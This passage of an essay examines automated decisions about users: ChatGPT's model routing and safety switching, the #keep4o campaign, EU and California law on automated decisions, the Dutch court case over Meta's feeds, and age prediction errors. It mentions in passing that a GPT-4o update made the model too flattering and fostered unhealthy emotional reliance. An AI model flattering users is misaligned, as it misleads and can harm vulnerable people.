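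The fast answers may not have served people better. People who give up on a slow answer show that the wait annoyed them, but they may never find out that a quick answer was wrong. The experiment on Twitter by Milli and colleagues had already shown that what keeps people on a platform can differ from what they say they want.

The third explanation is money. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* points out that the change reduced computing costs, and suggests that OpenAI expected many free users not to notice which model they had. It is expensive to have seven times as many people using a costly model for free, and OpenAI removed the router first for the people who paid least. But this explanation is inferred from the company's incentives, and no document or source has confirmed it. The order of removal also fits the engagement explanation, if people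 who pay nothing are less willing to wait.

All three could be true, and the public record doesn't show how much each mattered. To show that, OpenAI would have to publish results from giving the router to some users and not others, including how many in each group returned the next day, how good their answers were, and how much each group cost. OpenAI also doesn't appear to have published how many free users chose "Thinking" after December, which would show whether people had learned from the router that reasoning was worth asking for, or whether use fell back below 1%.

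In September 2026 OpenAI ended automatic switching to reasoning for Plus and Pro as well, giving no reason in its notes. The router was less needed by then because the models had taken over part of its job. OpenAI had described GPT-5.1 Instant, released in November 2025, as doing some light reasoning on harder questions by itself. In August 2026 the company said it wanted quick and deep answers to feel as if they came from one model, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI improves GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT*. Software therefore still decides how much reasoning a message gets, but when one model makes that decision internally, users can no longer tell from the model's name how much reasoning went into the answer.

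### Who wanted GPT-4o back?

GPT-4o stayed in the menu until 13 February 2026. OpenAI announced its retirement about two weeks earlier. According to Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026), the company said that GPT-5.2 had become the most popular choice and that people who missed GPT-4o's warmth could adjust the newer model's style. GPT-5.2's popularity is a weak argument because it was also the default.

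People who objected posted on X under the hashtag #keep4o, and two researchers have studied their posts. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English posts from 381 accounts, written from 6 to 14 August 2025. Two people coded every post. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described relying on it, for instance in creative work. Some posts did both, and more than half fitted none of the study's categories. One user had named the chatbot Rui and wrote that the chatbot was no longer Rui without GPT-4o. Another wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to."

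Lai then used word lists to test whether losing a choice went with a particular kind of protest. Among posts that mentioned a loss of choice, 27.7% also used the language of rights, such as consent or having a say, compared with 14.9% of other posts. The language of grief and friendship was not significantly more common in those posts. Lai concludes that the forced switch turned private grievances into a collective protest about rights.

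That is plausible, but the data can't show it. The posts come from a single nine-day period, and someone who writes that a change was "forced" on them is already close to complaining about rights. The most striking figure, 51.6%, comes from just 31 posts with strongly coercive wording. Posts that mentioned the lost choice in plainer terms used rights language no more often than posts that barely mentioned it. Lai calls the results associations in the body of the paper, but the abstract words them more strongly.

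Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, covers a much longer period, from August 2025 to March 2026, with 61,846 posts by 6,270 accounts in 38 languages. Wu had a language model sort them, and it was GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the model the posts were about. These were the most common reasons and demands:

| Reason for keeping GPT-4o | Share of posts giving a reason | Demand | Share of posts making a demand |
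|---|---|---|---|
| Trust and an ongoing relationship | 37% | OpenAI should explain itself and answer for its decisions | 46% |
| Its style and the quality of its replies | 31% | Restore or keep GPT-4o | 42% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29% | Stop routing and other changes to the model's behaviour | 21% |
| No equivalent replacement | 28% | Let users control which model they use | 20% |

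A post could count under more than one heading. People who appealed to users' rights were the most likely to give no other reason. They did so in 34% of those posts, compared with 11% of the posts about style. So some people seem to have wanted the choice for its own sake, as the participants in London did when they paid to pick their own shapes. The percentages are provisional because only one person had checked the model's sorting, on a sample of 200 posts, and that check covered only the reasons.

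Both researchers studied people who had already joined a campaign. The campaigners' posts can't show how many users preferred GPT-5 or never noticed the change. Wu's larger collection includes about one account for every 110,000 weekly users of ChatGPT in August 2025.

*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a study of how safely successive GPT models respond to vulnerable users, takes a less sympathetic view and suggests reading the campaign as grief at a broken attachment rather than a rational judgement about lost abilities. That is probably right for many posts. But people attached to a model can still be right that nobody consulted them, and Maes's condition doesn't require users to have a good reason for wanting to bypass an agent.

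Users' attachment to a model matters more if the model was harming some of them. OpenAI had said that GPT-5 reduced "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" compared with GPT-4o, and in April 2025 it had withdrawn an update that made GPT-4o too flattering. If a model is harmful in this way, a person's wish to keep it is weaker evidence that keeping it is good for them. This would be a serious argument for retiring GPT-4o, though a company making that argument would need to show how common the harm was. It also wouldn't justify removing a model overnight, because the people most dependent on it are likely to be hurt most by the loss.

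### Routing for safety

OpenAI had meanwhile begun to use the router for another purpose. On 2 September 2025 it announced that it would send some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model "regardless of which model a person first selected" (quoted by Wu). Later that month, after users noticed their conversations changing, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, explained in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that the system could switch models mid-chat when the topic was sensitive or emotional. He said that it made this decision separately for each message, that the switch was temporary, and that ChatGPT would name the active model if the user asked.

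A subscriber who had picked GPT-4o could thus get an answer from a different model. When ChatGPT routed for speed, users who chose a model got it, but in this case OpenAI deliberately removed that override. Whether it was entitled to do so depends on who benefits from the switch and what effect an override would have.

When a router picks a slow model for a hard question, the user gets a better answer but waits longer for it. The user can judge well whether the wait was worthwhile, and nobody is hurt if they switch the router off. The company has its own costs, so it may switch to the slow model at a different point than the user would. These are all reasons to let users override the router.

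Someone in acute distress, however, may prefer the more agreeable model because it agrees with them, even when they are wrong about something dangerous. If they could turn the safety switch off, it would fail some of the people it was meant for. This seems to me a better case than most for an exception to Maes's condition, because the person stands to benefit from the switch and could be badly harmed without it.

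But the exception covers less than OpenAI claimed. The phrase "sensitive and emotional topics" applies to a widow talking about her late husband and a novelist writing a quarrel, as well as a person at risk of suicide. The widow and the novelist lose a model they chose and get nothing they need in return. OpenAI's release notes give no figures for how often the software switches models or how often it is wrong. They also don't describe a way to contest a switch, whereas an adult whom ChatGPT's age prediction mistakes for a teenager can correct the error by proving their age.

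OpenAI also had little reason to keep the switch quiet. A breath tester in a car still works when the driver knows it is there. Determined users could already work out which words triggered the switch, because ChatGPT named the model to anyone who asked. Keeping quiet therefore could not stop them from avoiding those words and hiding their distress from software that might have helped. It only left unsuspecting users uninformed. A short notice beside the answer would have told them, and it might have prevented some of the anger in September.

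The better remedy is to make every available model respond well to distress, which reduces the need to switch. OpenAI moved towards this on 3 October 2025, when it said that an updated GPT-5 Instant handled distressed conversations as well as the reasoning model did. It began sending those conversations to Instant when people had chosen "Auto" or a non-reasoning model. OpenAI was therefore already sending free users' distressed messages to an Instant model when it removed the router in December, though Gizmodo worried that the removal took away a protection. The protection now depended on how good that model was, which outsiders could at least test. For people who had picked GPT-4o, the safety switch could still override their choice until OpenAI retired the model in February.

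OpenAI ended automatic switching for Plus and Pro in September 2026, but said that ChatGPT "can still switch automatically for safety purposes".

### The choices left by December 2026

The table shows what happened to an ordinary message if the user changed nothing, and the main alternatives.

| From | Free and Go | Plus and Pro |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Router | Router; "Fast", "Thinking" or GPT-4o by choice |
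| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Instant; "Thinking" by choice | Router; several models by choice |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant; "Thinking" by choice | Instant, Thinking or, on some plans, Pro; automatic switching becomes a setting |
| August 2026 | GPT-5.6 Luna; a "Think" button | GPT-5.6 Sol; a slider for effort |
| September 2026 | No change | Automatic switching to reasoning ends |
| October 2026 | GPT-6 Luna | GPT-6 Sol |

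Levytam (2026) reports in *OpenAI Brings GPT-6.2 to ChatGPT's Main Chat Tab* that OpenAI began bringing a version of GPT-6.2 Sol to ordinary chats in late November.

Paying users now have something close to Shneiderman's control panel. They can set the amount of reasoning next to the text box, and since June they have also been able to pick a model for a single message by holding down the send button on a phone. Free users have only a "Think" button, which makes Luna reason for longer but doesn't switch to a stronger model, as The Decoder points out. OpenAI replied that Luna was still better than the model free users had before. Free users get better answers in 2026 than they did in 2025, but they have less access to the company's best models.

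A label can also stay the same while the setting behind it changes. In September 2025 OpenAI let subscribers choose how long GPT-5 Thinking worked on a problem. It called the new default "Standard" and the longer time that Plus subscribers had been getting "Extended". Plus subscribers who did not change the setting therefore got less reasoning than before. In January 2026 OpenAI accidentally reduced "Extended" too, and did not restore it until 4 February. For more than three weeks, subscribers who had chosen "Extended" got less reasoning than they had selected, though the label had not changed. OpenAI disclosed the error itself. Users could hardly have proved it, because response times vary from one question to the next.

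OpenAI also kept some automatic switching that it did not call routing. In July 2026, ChatGPT moved people who had used up their allowance of GPT-5.5 Instant to a smaller model that did not appear in the menu. This is defensible, since the alternative was to stop the conversation, but a user deciding whether to trust an answer would want to know about the switch.

OpenAI has done least to restore the choice to stay with an old model. When it replaced the default model in May 2026, only paying users could keep the earlier one, and only for three months. In June it said that models would generally remain in ChatGPT for 90 days after a successor came out. *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (Blake, 2026) reports that complaints returned in November when the company set a date for retiring GPT-5.6, whose admirers considered GPT-6.2 inferior. Ninety days gives people who have built their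 work around a model time to test a replacement, but it doesn't help those who have tried the new model and still prefer the old one.

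## Legal cases and rules on automated decisions about users

The people who wanted GPT-4o back had chosen to use ChatGPT and told it what to do. Shneiderman and Maes were also thinking of users who give software instructions in 1997. But someone who is refused a phone contract because of a poor credit score has given the scoring software no instructions and may not know it exists.

An undo button would not help this applicant, because the decision is the phone company's and reversing it would tie the company to a customer it does not want. The applicant first needs to be told that software judged them, and then to be given an explanation, because nothing on their screen shows which facts counted. They may also want a person to decide instead, or to appeal a decision that software has already made. An interface already provides most of this to a user who drags a file into the wrong folder,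 but people whom a company scores usually get it only if a law requires it.

### When software decides alone

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018. Its Article 22 protects people from decisions that software makes alone, if those decisions have legal effects or affect them about as seriously, such as a lender's website automatically refusing a loan. A company can still automate the decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it and includes safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. When the company relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person have a human step in, give their side and contest the outcome. Article 15 adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

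These duties can also apply to a company that calculates scores for lenders, under a December 2023 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice. The case concerned SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency. A lender had turned down an applicant after SCHUFA supplied negative information. SCHUFA told the applicant the score and outlined its method, but kept the weights secret and argued that only its customers made decisions. The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant would have nobody to ask for an explanation, since the lender doesn't know how the score was calculated and the agency could say it hadn't made a decision.

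Whether a lender draws strongly on a score depends on how its staff use it. In the SCHUFA case, banks refused a loan almost every time an applicant had a low score. A bank whose staff overrule the score in 30 cases out of 100 would rely on it less, but the court gave no figure for how often staff must overrule a score before the bank no longer draws strongly on it.

Adding an employee at the end of an automated process may not be enough. In 2023 a Dutch appeal court ruled for drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated on suspicion of fraud. Uber said that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court thought their role was little more than symbolic. Giving reviewers a larger role does not always improve decisions. When Dietvorst and colleagues let people freely change a good model's forecasts, the forecasts got worse. Human review is most useful when the applicant can supply information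 the software lacked, for example that an unpaid bill belonged to the previous tenant.

To challenge an automated decision, the applicant has to know which facts to dispute. In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had automatically assessed her creditworthiness as too low. In February 2025 the Court of Justice held that such a customer is entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that the agency actually applied to her data. Giving her a complex formula would not be enough, but telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be. If the agency thinks the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must show the information to a regulator or court, which weighs the two sides' interests.

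Suppose a phone company requires a score of 600 and an applicant gets 570. The agency explains that it deducted 20 points for each of two late payments and 15 for a recent move. An applicant who has never paid late can see that the score should be 610. If the agency had said only that it considers "payment history", the applicant would have had no specific claim to correct.

In both cases, the Court of Justice answered questions from national courts about what the GDPR means. It did not decide whether the applicants should have been given the loan or the phone contract. The rulings also don't show how many people ask for an explanation or get an error corrected.

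The EU may still change Article 22. The court reads it as a prohibition, which protects people even if they never invoke it. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed, in its Digital Omnibus package, to rewrite it as a list of situations in which companies may automate decisions. A company could then claim that automation was necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the decision. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the change would remove a prohibition with limited exceptions. A draft by the national governments appeared to drop the change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026).

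EU governments agreed their position on the whole package on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the European Parliament still had to agree its own position before the two sides could negotiate. The existing Article 22 therefore still applies in December 2026.

### Opting out in California

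The California privacy agency's rules on automated decision-making technology require businesses to let people opt out of automated decisions, but don't prohibit those decisions. The rules took effect in January 2026, and businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The rules cover decisions about lending, housing, education, employment and health care. A business must also tell people beforehand that it will use the software, and explain on request how the software reached its decision about them.

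The rules apply only if software replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making. They don't apply if an employee understands the software's output, considers it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to decide differently. This test is more exact than the GDPR's, which leaves courts to decide how much the employee must do.

A business can refuse to offer an opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision. Many applicants may be better off with the appeal. If a lender lets anyone refuse scoring, people who expect a good score have little reason to refuse, so the lender can guess that most who do refuse expect a bad one and may treat them with suspicion. California forbids businesses from punishing people for using their privacy rights, but suspicion is hard to prove. Someone with a mistake in their file gains more from an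 appeal, because the reviewer can remove the mistake.

The rules exclude advertising and don't list anything resembling a ranked feed. EU law does regulate feeds, and a Dutch group has tested it in court.

### A feed that kept switching back

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the EU's main law on online platforms. Article 25 prohibits *dark patterns*, interfaces that deceive or manipulate people or otherwise seriously impair their ability to choose freely. Article 27 requires platforms to explain the main factors that determine the order of a feed. If a platform offers several orders, it must let users switch at any time, with a control they can easily reach from the feed. Article 38 requires the largest platforms to offer at least one option that does not rely on profiling, though it need not be the default.

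Meta had offered chronological feeds on Facebook and Instagram since March 2022, but the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom argued that they were hard to find and did not stay selected. *Uittreksel voor het Centraal Register voor Collectieve Acties* (2025), the group's summary of its claim, describes what users saw. Instagram's Android app showed only the Instagram logo, with no sign that other feeds existed. The iPhone app had a small "v" next to "For you", and Facebook put the choice in a separate settings menu. Users who found the chronological feed lost it when they closed the app, and they had to return to the profiled feed to read their direct messages. Every comment section opened in Meta's preferred order, even if the user had chosen a different one under the previous post.

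Bits of Freedom (2025) attributed the design to Meta's interest in showing people advertisements based on their behaviour. This is plausible, but a platform can break the DSA's rules on feed controls whatever its motive.

According to Golunova's *Dutch court orders Meta to ensure Dutch users' right* (2025), the group and other European organisations complained to the Irish regulator in April 2025. In September the group sued Meta in Amsterdam, using a fast procedure for urgent cases because the Netherlands was to hold an election on 29 October.

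The district court largely agreed with Bits of Freedom on 2 October. Its main reasoning, quoted in *Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026), was that users have to act deliberately to select a feed without profiling, so Meta could not treat a visit to another part of the app as a deliberate decision to undo that choice. The court said that making people choose again every time they open the app "leads to choice fatigue" and infringes their autonomy. It found this contrary to both Article 25 and the rules on feeds.

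The court gave Meta two weeks to make two changes for users in the Netherlands. Meta had to keep a user's choice of feed when they moved around the app or reopened it. It also had to make the option without profiling easy to reach on Facebook's home page, on Instagram's home page for Android, and in the short-video sections of both services. The penalty for not complying was €100,000 a day, up to €5 million.

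The parties also disagreed about how long the changes should take. Bits of Freedom thought two weeks was enough, noting that X, Bluesky and LinkedIn already had lasting settings. Meta told the district court it would need six to twelve months, and later asked for an extension until 31 January 2026. On 28 October, the day before the election, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal (2025) suspended the orders until 31 December. The judges accepted that a temporary fix would save little time and carry much greater risks. Meta made the changes on 6 January 2026, after the election that had made the case urgent and about three months after the district court's ruling. This was longer than Bits of Freedom had estimated but much shorter than Meta had.

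On appeal, Meta stopped contesting the finding that it had broken the DSA, saving that argument for full proceedings, and mainly argued that the case was not urgent. On 10 March, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal (2026) ruled that it was urgent and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million. Bits of Freedom had asked for €100 million. The increase means that Meta could ignore the orders for 100 days, rather than 50, before it reached the maximum and faced no further penalties.

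The group lost on one point, its argument that many people would not realise that the "v" on Instagram opened other feeds. The judges found it plausible enough that users would recognise the sign for a drop-down menu. They may be right, but a short user test would answer the question better than a court can. Liu and colleagues had found that many YouTube users don't know about its "Not interested" button.

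After the appeal ruling, a Meta spokesperson said the company was "confident in our compliance with the DSA", PYMNTS reported. In May, Bits of Freedom reported that Meta had appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court, which will check whether the lower courts applied the law correctly.

Meta also argued that the matter was for the European Commission and other regulators to decide, not national courts. Fabbri rejects this because people can also enforce the DSA by suing. Meta's point has some practical force, though, because the orders protect only Dutch users.

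The case shows that Maes's bypass condition should also require an override of a standing decision to last until the user changes it. Meta's users had a bypass from 2022, but it expired whenever they closed the app.

The judges could decide what Meta must offer, but they had no evidence on how many people would use it. About 4% of users were due to keep the old interface until mid-March while Meta fixed bugs. If that share applied to the 9.9 million Dutch people on Facebook, it would be nearly 400,000 of them. If Meta picked these users roughly at random, it could compare them with the rest to find out how many people stay with a chronological feed once the app remembers their choice. The Commission also wants this kind of information, and in August 2025 it invited bids for research that would include how often people change their feed settings.

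### Guessing a user's age

Age prediction is harder to notice than a ranked feed. OpenAI introduced it in ChatGPT in January 2026 to estimate whether an account belongs to someone under 18. It uses signals such as the user's stated age, the age of the account, its usual active hours and usage patterns over time. If it classifies the user as under 18, or the estimate is uncertain, ChatGPT applies its settings for teenagers, which limit graphic violence, sexual or violent role play, dangerous viral challenges and content that promotes extreme dieting.

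People can check in their settings whether these limits apply. An adult can have them removed by sending a selfie or an identity document to Persona, a company that verifies ages. This works as an appeal, but the adult must provide more personal data to correct a guess they didn't request.

Character.AI, a service for talking with invented characters, stopped offering open-ended conversations to people under 18 in November 2025. An adult whom its software wrongly classifies as under 18 loses the main thing the service offers. Article 22 of the GDPR is more likely to cover this loss than a limit on violent role play, although neither is obviously as serious as being refused a loan.

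Even accurate software makes many such mistakes. In a made-up example, a service has 1,000,000 accounts, 10% of which belong to minors. The software catches 95% of the minors and wrongly flags 5% of the adults.

| | Minors | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95,000 | 45,000 |
| Not flagged | 5,000 | 855,000 |

The service restricts 140,000 accounts, of which 95,000, or 68%, belong to minors. Nearly a third of the people it restricts are adults, even though it classifies 95% of adults correctly. If only 2% of accounts belonged to minors, the same software would flag 19,000 minors and 49,000 adults, so 28% of the flagged accounts would belong to minors.

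Suppose the company in the original example flagged accounts more readily, catching 99% of minors but wrongly flagging 15% of adults. It would protect 4,000 more minors and restrict 90,000 more adults, or about 22 adults for each extra minor. That might be acceptable if the adults lost only some violent role play and could easily get it back, but it would be much harder to justify if they lost their accounts.

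Appeals correct only some of the errors. If 40% of the 45,000 adults prove their age, 27,000 stay restricted. Some of them won't care, but others will have no suitable document, won't want to send a picture of their face, or will never learn why ChatGPT refused a request. The 5,000 minors the software missed are unlikely to appeal. A company that judges its software by the number of complaints will therefore overlook the mistakes that matter most for child safety.

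### Who should be able to refuse?

Many teenagers would switch off the settings for teenagers if anyone could, which is a good reason to refuse a simple opt-out. It doesn't justify denying adults a way to prove their age, since the restriction was never meant for them. A company should also tell people when it restricts them, because OpenAI's unannounced safety routing showed that secrecy achieves little.

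Fraud detection raises a similar problem, because fraudsters would opt out. Under the GDPR's preamble, a law may authorise automated decisions for purposes that include preventing fraud and tax evasion. Secrecy is also easier to justify for fraud detection than for age prediction. If a bank announced that it delays transfers above €900 to new recipients, thieves would send €890. But the bank can keep that rule private while telling customers when it has blocked a payment and letting them show that the payment is genuine. Uber's drivers had lost work over suspected fraud, so they had a strong claim to a proper review. If a company says that even a partial explanation would help criminals, a court or regulator can examine the rule in private, much as the Court of Justice required for trade secrets.

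A spam filter classifies senders for the benefit of the people who read the mail. Readers should be able to look in the spam folder and rescue a message, or turn the filter off. Senders can't have the same right, because spammers would use it to disable the filter. But a small business whose invoices keep landing in spam folders still needs a way to find out and get the mistake corrected.

A lender has a weaker case for refusing to let people opt out of automated scoring. It can reasonably insist on assessing applicants, since it bears much of the loss if they don't repay. But an employee can make the assessment, so the lender's main argument against a human decision is cost.

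For the largest services, cost is a serious argument against having employees review appeals. If all 45,000 misflagged adults in the example appealed and each case took an employee ten minutes, the work would take 7,500 hours, or about four people for a year. A service with a million accounts could probably afford that. At the same error rates, a service with 1.2 billion users would need about 5,000 people. This helps explain why companies use automated selfie checks, but those checks can also be wrong, so adults who fail them still need a way to appeal to a person.

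The Commission has announced an EU Kids Act that would set EU-wide age limits for social media. Bits of Freedom shares the concern about social media's effect on children but opposes the age limits. If platforms enforce the limits by using software to guess users' ages, an adult mistaken for a minor could lose a whole account instead of a few features.
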